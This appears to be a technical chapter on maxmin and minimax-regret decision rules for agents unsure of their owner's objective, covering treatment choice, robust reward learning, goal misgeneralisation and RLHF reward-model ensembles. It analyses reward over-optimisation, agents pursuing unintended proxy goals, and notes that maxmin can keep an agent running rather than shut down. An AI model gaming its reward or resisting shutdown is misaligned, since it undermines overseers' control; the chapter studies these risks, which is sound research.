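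The agent also needs a reason to follow the result of the coin toss. Suppose the toss selects Stop, which has a probability of 1 in 21. The agent has learned nothing about the file, so if it applied minimax regret again, it would toss again. Its designer would have to commit it to the first result. Even then, whether the agent stopped would not depend on anything its owner had done.

Minimax regret does not always lead to splitting either. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* (Stoye 2006) shows that with three or more undominated treatments, the rule may give everyone the same one. Suppose the agent in case A can also compress the files, which is worth 8 under Space and −2 under Records. Compressing all of them has a regret of 2 under each objective, and every mixture has a higher maximum regret. With two objectives, a single option can beat every mixture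 only if its regrets under both are equal.

### The axioms behind each rule

The systematic comparison of these rules goes back to Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum. Milnor listed axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy, and asked which rules satisfy them. Puppe and Schlag prove an updated version of the results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006).

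Maxmin and minimax regret both satisfy six axioms. The agent can rank all the options in a menu without contradiction. Relabelling the options or the objectives does not affect the ranking. An option that is strictly better under every objective ranks higher. The ranking is continuous, so a small enough change in the payoffs cannot overturn a strict preference. Listing an objective twice does not change the ranking. A fair coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either.

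The rules disagree about two further conditions.

| Condition | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an option leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged | Always | Only if, under each objective, some old option is at least as good as the new one |
| Mixing in a risk that the agent cannot influence leaves the ranking unchanged | Only if the risk is worth the same under every objective | Always |

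Puppe and Schlag prove that each rule is the only one that satisfies both the six shared axioms and those in its own column of the table, provided the payoffs under different objectives overlap.

To see what the second condition involves, suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent's choice in case B takes effect. If it lands tails, a backup program produces a result worth 0 under Space and 4 under Records, whatever the agent chose. Before the toss, Delete has an expected value of 10 under Space and 1.5 under Records, and Stop has 0 and 2, so maxmin ranks Delete above Stop. But the agent's choice matters only if the coin lands heads, which leaves exactly case B, where maxmin prefers Stop. An agent following maxmin would therefore plan to delete if the coin lands heads, then refuse once it does. Minimax regret ranks Delete first both before the toss and after heads, because the coin only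 halves every regret.

This condition is a form of the independence axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern used for expected utility. Stoye (2011) compares the main criteria of statistical decision theory and identifies this condition as the axiom that selects minimax regret over maxmin. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) give a simpler version called bonus invariance, which maxmin also violates. Under bonus invariance, a bonus or penalty that the agent receives whatever it does should not change its choice.

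Milnor's proof derives maxmin's pessimism from axioms that do not mention the worst case. Take an option worth −1, −1 and 20 under three objectives, and another worth −1, 20 and −1. Relabelling the objectives turns one into the other, so they are equally good. A coin toss between them is worth −1, 9.5 and 9.5, and must be at least as good as either. Since repeated values don't matter, an option with values −1 and 9.5 is at least as good as one with values −1 and 20. Repeating the step brings the top value down towards −1 without ever making the option worse, so the top value cannot matter.

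The argument also requires that adding options not change the ranking of the existing ones, so it does not apply to minimax regret. A Bayesian would object to an earlier step, the relabelling, because Space and Records are not interchangeable if Space is more probable.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin with a set of priors. Their agent likes to hedge between equally good options, and it satisfies the independence condition when options are mixed with one worth the same in every state. They proved that such an agent chooses as if it had a set of priors and maximised the lowest expected value across them.

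The requirement that payoffs overlap matters for the bleak objective. Puppe and Schlag consider two options, the first worth 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and the second worth 1 and 10. Maxmin selects the second. But if every possible payoff in the bad state is below every possible payoff in the good one, Milnor's axioms also allow the agent to ignore the bad state and select the first. Relabelling the states does not rule this out, because no payoff can occur in both. So if the owner would be miserable under one objective whatever the agent did, the axioms alone do not require the agent to base its choice on that objective.

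### How an unused option changes the choice

Minimax regret's weakness lies in the first condition of the table. Suppose the agent in case B has another option, Copy, which writes a second copy of every old file into the free space. Copy is worth 25 under Records, because it makes the files safer, and −100 under Space, because it makes the clutter far worse.

| Option | Value (Space, Records) | Regret under Space | Regret under Records | Largest regret | Largest regret without Copy |
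|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | (20, −1) | 0 | 26 | 26 | 1 |
| Stop | (0, 0) | 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Copy | (−100, 25) | 120 | 0 | 120 | – |

With Copy available, the agent stops instead of deleting the files. It never chooses Copy, but Copy raises the best achievable value under Records from 0 to 25, which adds 25 to the regret of the other two options there. Under minimax regret, Delete beats either Stop or Copy in a pairwise choice, yet Stop wins when all three are available. Maxmin selects Stop with or without Copy.

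An extra option can also make an agent act when it would otherwise have stopped. If Delete is worth 10 under Space and −11 under Records, and Stop is worth 0 under both, minimax regret selects Stop, whose largest regret is 10 compared with 11 for Delete. Suppose the agent then discovers a drastic way of freeing space, worth 15 under Space and −200 under Records. Stop's largest regret rises to 15 while Delete's stays at 11, so the agent deletes the files, even though it would never use the drastic method itself.

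Randomising changes these results, but the best mixture still depends on whether Copy is available. In case B, the best mixture without Copy deletes with probability 20/21 and otherwise stops. With Copy available, the best mixture deletes with probability 60/73, copies with probability 13/73, and never stops.

The usual defence is that regret ought to depend on what the agent could have achieved. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests treating the largest regret as the most a policymaker would have to pay if she had to compensate people for every wrong decision. On this reading, Copy matters even if nobody uses it. An owner with the Records objective could have been 25 better off than at the start, and the agent that deleted her files owes her 26.

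Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence more positively, as the behaviour by which an observer can recognise ambiguity. The file store example supports this, because the reversal can happen only if the agent has no definite probability for Space. If it had one, Copy would add the same amount to the expected regret of Delete and of Stop, and Delete would be better than Stop whenever that probability was above 1/21, with or without Copy.

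These replies are persuasive when something outside the decision fixes the options, as when a doctor has two licensed treatments. They are weaker when the agent can invent its own options. The compensation argument compares the agent's choice with Copy, even though choosing Copy would have been reckless, with a regret of 120 under Space. A file-tidying agent can always think of another thing to do with a file. Someone has to decide which of these count as options, and that decision may determine whether the agent stops.

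### Choosing after seeing data

Researchers who study treatments usually have some relevant data, unlike the agent in the file store, which has none that bear on the old copies. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) applies minimax regret to a planner who, before seeing the results of a randomised experiment, must choose a rule that assigns a treatment decision to each possible set of results. Regret here is an average over the samples that the experiment might produce.

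In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye ask what the standard criteria recommend when even unlimited data may not reveal the better choice. Their policymaker chooses the share of a population to receive a new policy, and welfare rises or falls in proportion to that share. Her data are normally distributed with a known variance, but different states of the world can produce data with the same mean. The simplest example is the earlier study-population problem, in which the effect in her own population is within *k* of the effect she can estimate.

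If a policymaker compares rules by their average results in each state, no rule dominates any other. If *k* is 1, even the rule of adopting the policy only when the estimate lies between 3 and 4 is undominated.

To see why, suppose another rule dominated hers. A study effect of 0.5 is compatible with an effect of either 1.5 or −0.5 in her own population. If the other rule adopted the policy more often than hers at that study effect, it would do worse when the true effect was −0.5. If it adopted less often, it would do worse when the true effect was 1.5. So both rules must adopt equally often, and the same holds at every study effect between −1 and 1. Normal distributions have a property called completeness, which implies that two rules that adopt equally often throughout such an interval are the same, except on samples with probability zero. The other rule therefore cannot dominate hers.

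The result is surprising because without the ambiguity, when *k* is 0, any rule that does not adopt above some cut-off and reject below it is dominated, as Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved in 1956. The result also requires that errors can be of any size. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example in which the estimate is never off by more than 1 and *k* is 1. An estimate above 2 then proves that the policy helps, so always tossing a coin is worse than adopting above 2, rejecting below −2 and tossing a coin in between.

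Maxmin has the opposite problem, because it recommends keeping the status quo whatever the data. The theorem requires the status quo's lowest value across all states to equal its lowest value across the states where it is the better choice. No rule can do better than the status quo in those states, so no rule's worst-case value can exceed that lowest value. Never adopting the policy achieves it. Cases A and B satisfy the condition, with Stop as the status quo. Case C violates it, because Stop's lowest value occurs under Space, where Delete is better.

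Minimax regret does respond to data. Suppose the study effect is 0, so that the effect in the policymaker's population may be anything from −*k* to *k*. If she adopts the policy with probability *q*, her expected regret is (1 − *q*)*k* when the true effect is *k*, and *qk* when it is −*k*. The data have the same distribution in both states, so *q* must be the same in both. At least one of these regrets is therefore *k*/2 or more, and no rule can guarantee an expected regret below *k*/2.

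A rule that achieves *k*/2 must adopt half the time at a study effect of 0 and have no higher regret anywhere else. If the study effect is μ, the true effect could be as high as μ + *k*. Writing *q*(μ) for the average probability of adoption, the regret in that state is (μ + *k*)(1 − *q*(μ)). For this to peak at μ = 0, its slope there must be zero:

$$\tfrac12 - k\,q'(0)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q'(0)=\frac{1}{2k}$$

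If the policymaker adopts whenever the estimate is positive, *q* rises at a rate of 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard error. This is too steep once *k* exceeds √(π/2)σ, or about 1.25σ. The policymaker then has to randomise for some estimates so that *q* rises more slowly. Stoye (2012) studied this problem of experiments whose results may mislead even in large samples in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) credits him with showing that, when *k* is above this threshold, the smallest achievable maximum regret is *k*/2.

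Infinitely many rules rise at the right rate without exceeding *k*/2 elsewhere. Montiel Olea and colleagues found one that increases the share linearly from 0 to 1 as the estimate goes from −ρ to ρ, where ρ solves ρ = *k*(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)) and Φ is the normal distribution function. Another follows a smooth S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1. Any weighted average of the two is also optimal. The general theorem requires the set of possible states to be convex and to contain the mirror image of each member. It also requires the mean of the data and the policy's benefit to change linearly with the state.

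With the earlier figures (a standard deviation of 10 and *k* = 1), the policymaker should follow the sign of the estimate if she has at most 157 observations. With more observations, she should sometimes randomise, and her largest regret stays at 0.5 however many she collects. Minimax regret gives her no reason to prefer either the straight-line rule or the S-shaped rule. With 10,000 observations and an estimate of 0.5, she would give the policy to 75 percent of people under the straight-line rule and 74 percent under the S-shaped rule. With an estimate of 1, she would give it to everyone under the straight-line rule but only 90 percent under the S-shaped rule.

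Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that randomises least, since people may object to unequal treatment and splitting a policy is inconvenient. The straight-line rule has the narrowest range of randomisation among the symmetric, steadily increasing rules they consider. It randomises only when the estimated bounds on the effect include both positive and negative values. A policymaker could avoid overt randomising by basing her choice on an irrelevant detail of the data, such as the last digit of the estimate, but her decisions would then switch back and forth as the estimate rose.

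Rules that minimise the largest regret can still differ greatly in performance. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) studies a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, and describes a case in which four rules minimise the largest regret. Three of them ignore the data. In one set of simulations, the average regret of the four rules ranged from 0 to 0.43.

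A problem with missing data shows more clearly how a planner who uses minimax regret goes from following the evidence to ignoring it. In Stoye's 2007 paper, the planner compares two treatments whose outcomes are success or failure. Her sample represents only a known share *p* of the population, and she knows nothing about the rest. The minimax regret rule for this problem takes three forms.

| Share represented by the sample | Minimax-regret rule |
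|---|---|
| Above a cut-off that rises with sample size | Give everyone the treatment that did better in the sample |
| Between one half and the cut-off | Choose at random between following the sample and the fractional rule |
| One half or less | Use the fractional rule |

The fractional rule is the *G*/(*G* + *D*) formula again. If treatment 1 has a success rate in the sample that is Δ higher than treatment 2's, its advantage in the whole population could be as large as *p*Δ + (1 − *p*), and its disadvantage could be as large as (1 − *p*) − *p*Δ. The share for treatment 1 is therefore

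$$a=\frac12+\frac{p\,\Delta}{2(1-p)}$$

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. If *p* is one half and treatment 1 did better by 20 percentage points, 60 percent of people get it. If *p* is one tenth, only 51 percent do. When the planner cannot rule out that *p* is 0, she tosses a fair coin whatever the sample shows.

Stoye proves that if the sample represents only a share *p* < 1 of the population, the guaranteed regret reaches its limit of (1 − *p*)/2 at a finite sample size, beyond which more data cannot reduce it. His formula for the cut-off implies that for a share of 80 percent, this happens at 25 people.

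### From treatments to objectives

Some of these results apply to unknown objectives with little change. Suppose the owner gives noisy ratings of how much she wants files cleared after a year of disuse, and the agent assumes that her feelings about files unused for five years differ by at most *k*. This problem has the same structure as the study-population problem. Every rule would be undominated, and beyond a certain number of ratings, asking for more would not lower the agent's guaranteed regret.

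The file store is the extreme case, corresponding to a sample that represents none of the population. There are many optimal rules in this case, but this is harmless because they all delete with the same overall probability, *G*/(*G* + *D*).

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Candidate objectives have no common unit, unlike treatments judged by survival. The theorem about many solutions also requires mirror-image states, which case A has but cases B and C lack.

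The guarantee also means less to an agent with one owner. Opocher stresses that minimax regret protects the average result over all the samples a research design might produce, not the recommendation from the sample actually drawn. That average may reassure a public agency that runs many experiments, but the file-tidying agent has only one history of instructions. Opocher adds that the worst case is often an extreme and implausible state. An agent that admits every objective consistent with its instructions has the same problem, because an objective that hardly anyone holds may determine its choice.

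The proof of the maxmin theorem does not require the status quo to be shutdown, so the rule can make an agent hard to stop. Suppose that letting an agent continue is worth 0 under every objective, while shutting it down might help or harm. Continuing is then the status quo, and maxmin keeps the agent running. If the agent's evidence about what the owner wants is noisy in the way the theorem assumes, no amount of evidence in favour of stopping would change the choice.

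## Computing policies that are robust to a set of reward functions

So far the agent in the file store has had two or three options, few enough to list in a table. An agent that acts over many steps chooses among policies instead. With 10 states and 5 actions, it has 5¹⁰ (almost 10 million) policies that pick one action in each state, not counting those that randomise. Maxmin and minimax regret still apply, but the agent needs a way to find the best policy without examining every one.

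### Policies as visitation frequencies

The usual method describes a policy by its visitation frequencies, which are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. In the earlier trash example, where γ is 0.9, a policy that always takes the trash route has a visitation frequency of 1 for moving the file and 0.9 for emptying the trash one step later. The rewards for these actions are 0 and 5, so the policy's value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, as before.

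In general, a policy with frequencies *f* has the value

$$r\cdot f=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

under the reward function *r*. This is linear in the rewards and also in the frequencies. If the agent deletes at once a third of the time, its frequencies are 1/3 for deleting, 2/3 for moving the file and 0.6 for emptying the trash. The policy is worth about 4.33, a third of the way from 4.5 down to the 4 that deleting at once yields.

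Some lists of numbers don't describe any policy, because an agent cannot act in a state more often than it arrives there. Valid frequencies are never negative, and for every state *s* they satisfy

$$\sum_a f(s,a)=\alpha(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,f(s',a')$$

where α(*s*) is the probability of starting in *s*, and *P*(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) is the probability that action *a*′ in state *s*′ leads to *s*. For the trash, this says 0.6 = 0 + 0.9 × 2/3. To recover the policy, the agent divides each action's frequency by the total for its state.

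Let *F* be the set of valid frequencies and ℛ the candidate set of reward functions. Maxmin and minimax regret become

$$\max_{f\in F}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ r\cdot f \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{f\in F}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \max_{g\in F}\ (r\cdot g-r\cdot f)$$

where *g* stands for the policy that would have been best under *r*. If ℛ has only a few members, both problems are linear programs, which computers solve quickly. For maxmin, the program looks for the largest number *t* such that some policy is worth at least *t* under every candidate. For minimax regret, the agent first finds the best achievable value under each candidate. It then looks for the smallest δ such that some policy falls short of these values by at most δ.

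An agent that acts repeatedly can hedge without randomizing. Suppose that in case A it finds one old file on Monday and another on Tuesday. If it deletes one and keeps the other, its total regret is 10 whichever objective is right. Its regret may be 20 if it deletes both or keeps both, so minimax regret selects deleting just one.

This works only because the owner has the same objective on both days. An algorithm that treated each day separately would also guard against an owner who wanted Monday's file kept and Tuesday's deleted. Against such an owner, any plan that never randomises could have a regret of 20. Regan and Boutilier (2009) reject step-by-step planning for this reason in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent acting over time, with states, actions and rewards.) Planners that apply maxmin to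 uncertain dynamics can work backwards one step at a time, but a planner that minimises regret has to hold the reward function fixed across all steps.

### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier describe the candidate set by linear inequalities, such as an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. The set then has infinitely many members, but only its corners matter, because a policy's regret is a convex function of the reward and so is largest at a corner. Bounding the 50 rewards in a problem with 10 states and 5 actions still gives 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004) observe in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* that even for one-off decisions, computing minimax regret directly is often infeasible because the sets of decisions and utility functions are so complex.

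Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by adding reward functions one at a time:

1. Start with a short list of reward functions, which may be arbitrary.
2. Find the policy whose largest regret over the list is smallest.
3. Search the whole candidate set for the reward function under which this policy has the most regret.
4. If that regret is no larger than the figure from step 2, stop. Otherwise add the reward function to the list and return to step 2.

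We can do a short run by hand on Case A if we add a third option, Compress, worth 4 under Space and −1 under Records. This is a milder compression than the one in the previous section. The regrets under Space and Records are 0 and 10 for Delete, 10 and 0 for Stop, and 6 and 1 for Compress.

| Round | List | Policy from step 2 | Largest regret on the list | Largest regret on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
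| 1 | Space | Delete | 0 | 10, under Records |
| 2 | Space, Records | Delete 1/3, Compress 2/3 | 4 | 4 |

With only Space on the list, the solver picks Delete, which has no regret there. The search in step 3 then returns Records, where Delete has a regret of 10. Once both objectives are on the list, the solver chooses Delete with probability *a* and Compress with probability 1 − *a*. The regret of this mixture is 6(1 − *a*) under Space and 10*a* + (1 − *a*) under Records, which are equal at *a* = 1/3. The search finds no objective that gives the mixture a regret above 4, so the run ends. The mixture never chooses Stop, whereas maxmin would always choose it, because both other options have a negative value under Records.

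The answer stays the same if the candidate set also contains every blend of Space and Records. An owner whose values were 60 percent Space and 40 percent Records would get 2 from Delete, 2 from Compress and 0 from Stop, so she would have no regret about the mixture.

Step 2 is an ordinary linear program. Step 3 is much harder because it multiplies an unknown reward function by an unknown rival policy. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a program with a binary variable for each action in each state, indicating whether the rival policy takes that action. They found exact solutions practical only for small problems. A shortcut that allows fractional values had an average error in minimax regret of well under 10 percent. However, it can miss the worst reward function, so its final figure for minimax regret is only a lower bound.

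Their experiments also tested how much of a reward function an agent needs to know. They used 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, which is tiny by current standards. A program started with bounds on each reward and asked "is this reward at least *b*?", with *b* halfway between the bounds. One strategy always asked about the reward with the widest bounds. Another multiplied the width of each reward's bounds by how often the current policy, or the rival policy from step 3, took the corresponding action, and asked about the reward with the largest product.

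With minimax regret, the second strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. By the end, the total width of the bounds was still 67.8 percent of its original value. Asking about the widest bounds reduced the total width to 15.6 percent, but regret fell more slowly. Most of the ambiguity about the reward function therefore did not affect what the agent should do.

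A second problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, had 90 states and 10 actions. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 percent of the 900 rewards. Planning with maxmin instead led to questions about 68 percent of the rewards and produced worse policies. In the random problems, the minimax-regret policies even had better worst-case values than the maxmin policies after the early stages, because the questions asked under minimax regret had narrowed the bounds that mattered.

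These programs could query any reward directly. For the file-tidying agent, one answer about the value of deleting an old copy would distinguish Space from Records.

### Measuring what the feedback leaves open

If no further feedback is available, the agent can at least calculate how much the ambiguity might cost. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure this cost for any task that relies on a learned reward function. A task consists of a set *X* of possible answers and a loss *L*(*r*, *x*), which is the cost of giving answer *x* if *r* is the true reward function. The robust choice is the answer with the smallest worst-case loss, and that loss is

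$$\mathcal I=\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x)$$

Lazzati and Metelli call this number the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. When the task is to find a good policy, the loss is regret and the robust choice is the minimax-regret policy. In case A, the uninformativeness of the owner's instructions is 5 if the agent can only mix Delete and Stop, and 4 if it can also compress. In case B, it is 0.95, but it rises to about 21.4 if the agent can also make extra copies, as in the previous section. The instructions are the same throughout, so the measure depends on the agent's options as well as on the instructions.

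Their approach is less strict than a test that requires every candidate to recommend the same policy. In one of their examples, the first candidate values three actions at 1, 0 and 0, and the second values them at 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The candidates disagree about the best action, but if Δ is 0.1, the first action loses at most 0.1 relative to the best action under either candidate. Lazzati and Metelli say that mixing the first two actions equally would be better still. This appears to be a slip, because the equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first candidate. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 10/11 and loses at most about 0.09.

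When the task is to output a reward function, the robust answer may lie outside the candidate set. In case A, the midpoint between Space and Records assigns 0 to both Delete and Stop. It is as close as possible to both objectives, but an owner with either objective would reject it.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses demonstrations and comparisons to estimate how much better one given policy is than another, which is a narrower problem than choosing a policy. It finds the largest difference *M* and the smallest difference *m* that fit the feedback, and reports the midpoint (*M* + *m*)/2, which has a worst-case error of (*M* − *m*)/2. Each search optimizes a linear objective over a convex set of rewards, so the algorithm needs no binary variables.

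In a small simulation, a person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Always steering right is worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL computed that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so it returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary candidate could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The interval includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy Alice preferred.

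If the agent must choose one of the two policies and cannot randomise, a positive midpoint still always means that minimax regret selects the first policy of the pair. In this example, the largest regret is 0.62 for steering right and 1.02 for steering left. But Rob-ReL does not search for a policy, and Lazzati and Metelli say that no single simple algorithm can handle every task in their framework.

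Their guarantee separates the two kinds of uncertainty from the first section. With high probability, Rob-ReL's error is at most ℐ + ε, where ε comes from estimating policies and dynamics from finite data. The data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², but more data does not change ℐ. The proof assumes that at least one reward function satisfies every piece of feedback by some margin.

### Searching for the worst situation

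In the programs above, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) has the adversary pick the agent's surroundings instead. The paper studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. Its main example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to run to that corner.

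The proxy is the unintended goal. Total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A maze is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy scores more than *C* below the best possible value on the true goal. It is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β their share once the agent is in use.

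Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize average reward but may end slightly below the maximum. If training stops within ε of the best average and α is at most ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. In use, this policy falls short on the true goal by more than β*C*. For example, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so if those mazes are 1 percent of the total, its average loss in training is at most 0.01. The theorem shows that training can produce such a mouse, but not that it is likely to.

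The second theorem is that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its expected value is within ε of the best achievable under any distribution of mazes. The proof depends on the assumption that the agent can see which maze it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero.

An agent with several candidate objectives cannot observe which one is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a version of the theorem for agents that cannot observe everything about the maze, but its guarantee is weaker by the amount of regret that no fixed policy can avoid. The file-tidying agent's difficulty comes entirely from this unavoidable regret. In case A, no mixture of Delete and Stop has a largest regret below 5.

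The experiments used three environments on 13 × 13 grids. Ordinary training drew mazes at random, and the share of distinguishing mazes ranged from none to all. The regret-based methods stored mazes in which the agent's estimated regret was high and trained the agent on those more often.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
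| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

In the first environment, every regret-based method learned the true goal when only 1 percent of the mazes were distinguishing. The strongest method edited stored mazes to make similar ones and calculated regret exactly. It remained robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. On the dish mazes, ordinary training achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

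The exact regret calculation used a graph algorithm that would not be available for most tasks. On keys and chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used a practical estimate based on the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in a maze. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the distinguishing mazes, so the estimate underestimated the regret there.

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace regret with the lowest expected reward. An adversary that minimizes reward can then choose a maze in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy scores 0 there, so every policy satisfies maxmin, including one that runs to the corner. The bleak objective in the previous section causes the same problem, because nothing would please an owner with that objective. Using regret automatically excludes such mazes, because a policy has no regret when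 no other policy could have done better.

For most training mixtures in the corner environment, around 80 percent of the mazes in the maxmin adversary's store were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated non-distinguishing mazes. The resulting agents performed poorly even in ordinary mazes. So although the theory shows that maxmin permits agents to learn the wrong goal, the experiments mostly show agents that failed to learn any goal well.

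The positive results for regret depend on a reliable reward signal for the true goal in the distinguishing mazes. The mouse gets its reward for reaching the cheese, wherever the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, and suggest that future work treat the goal as underspecified there. In the file store, the single old copies are the distinguishing cases. A search for high regret could show the agent more of them, but the owner's instructions provide no way to score what it does with them.

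### From demonstrations to reward ensembles

Researchers had been planning for the worst reward function long before these experiments. Lazzati and Metelli point out that several methods of learning from demonstrations make a robust choice, including one that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007. These methods compare the agent's policy with the demonstrator's:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big(J^{\pi}(r)-J^{\text{demo}}(r)\big)$$

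Here *J* is a policy's value under *r*. The agent can always guarantee 0 by copying the demonstrator, so the chosen policy is at least as good as hers under every candidate. This is maxmin with the zero point at the demonstrator's policy. If she always left old files alone, the agent would do the same in all three cases, because Delete is worse under Records.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied worst-case planning to reward functions that designers write themselves. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. If she never considered lava, for example, lava is harmless under some of the reward functions consistent with the one she wrote and disastrous under others, so an agent that plans for the worst of them avoids lava.

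Developers of language models face a similar problem with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. If developers train a language model to maximise this score, its answers may eventually get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. One defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores.

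*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine scores from several reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If three reward models score one answer 8, 8 and 2 and another 5, 5 and 5, taking the mean ranks the first answer higher, by 6 to 5. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, by 5 to 2, and so does the third rule with a multiple of one quarter, by 5 to 4.

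Taking the lowest score for each answer is stricter than maxmin over the candidate set, because the worst-case reward model can change from one answer to the next. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 10 and 0, while another scores them 0 and 10. A language model that gives each answer half the time averages 5 under either reward model, so its maxmin value is 5. But the lowest score for each answer is 0, so its value under the per-answer rule is 0.

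The lowest score also means little unless the reward models share a zero point. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this in a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The method sets the average reward of the answers in the data to zero before taking the minimum.

Other recent work seeks a compromise between the mean and the worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. One can then plan for the worst nearby distribution, with a penalty for distance from the original. In the standard form, the effective score is −(1/η) ln E[exp(−η*r*)], where η sets the degree of caution. If an answer is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, its effective score is about −4.3 when η is 0.1. *Towards Reliable,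 Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also accounts for reward uncertainty when training the language model, and estimates that uncertainty from an ensemble or by prompting a language model.

These methods depend on the reward models making different mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that taking the lowest score prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the true reward. If they all overestimate the same answer, the lowest score is also too high.

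Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter when a system averages the scores. If each of *J* reward models has an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With five reward models and a correlation of one half, the variance of their average is 0.6σ², about the same as with 1.7 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot reduce the variance below that of two independent models.

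Searching for high scores makes the remaining error worse. Afrin and Shihab show that if a system picks the highest-scoring of *K* answers, and the errors on each question are normally distributed with mean zero and variance *v*, the score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) in expectation. With σ = 1 and 100 answers, this limit is 3.0 for a single reward model, 2.4 for the five correlated ones and 1.4 for five independent ones. With 10,000 answers, the limit for the correlated ensemble rises to 3.3, higher than the single model's limit with 100 answers.

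The earlier experiments that Afrin and Shihab review are consistent with this. Ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when the reward models already differed before the final stage of training, but they did not remove errors that all the models shared. In a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

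Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. Adding any quantity that averages zero over the possible answers to the true quality of each answer, and subtracting it from every reward model's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. For instance, if every reward model gives long answers higher scores, long answers may really be better or the reward models may share a bias. No rule for combining the scores, including taking the minimum, can distinguish between these explanations.

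An ensemble trained on the file owner's instructions could fail in the same way. Its members would all learn that idle duplicates should be deleted, and might all apply this to idle single copies too. Choosing by the lowest score would then favour Delete, even though Records fits the instructions equally well. The ensemble is a sample from the candidate set, and members trained by similar methods may all come from the same part of it.

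Detecting an error that the whole ensemble shares requires evidence from outside the ensemble or a further assumption. Afrin and Shihab warn that one outside judge is not enough, because random errors in its ratings look exactly like a shared error. Two outside measures with independent errors avoid this problem. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an exact check, where one exists, with a judge that had no part in the ensemble.

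## Asking the human when the candidate objectives disagree

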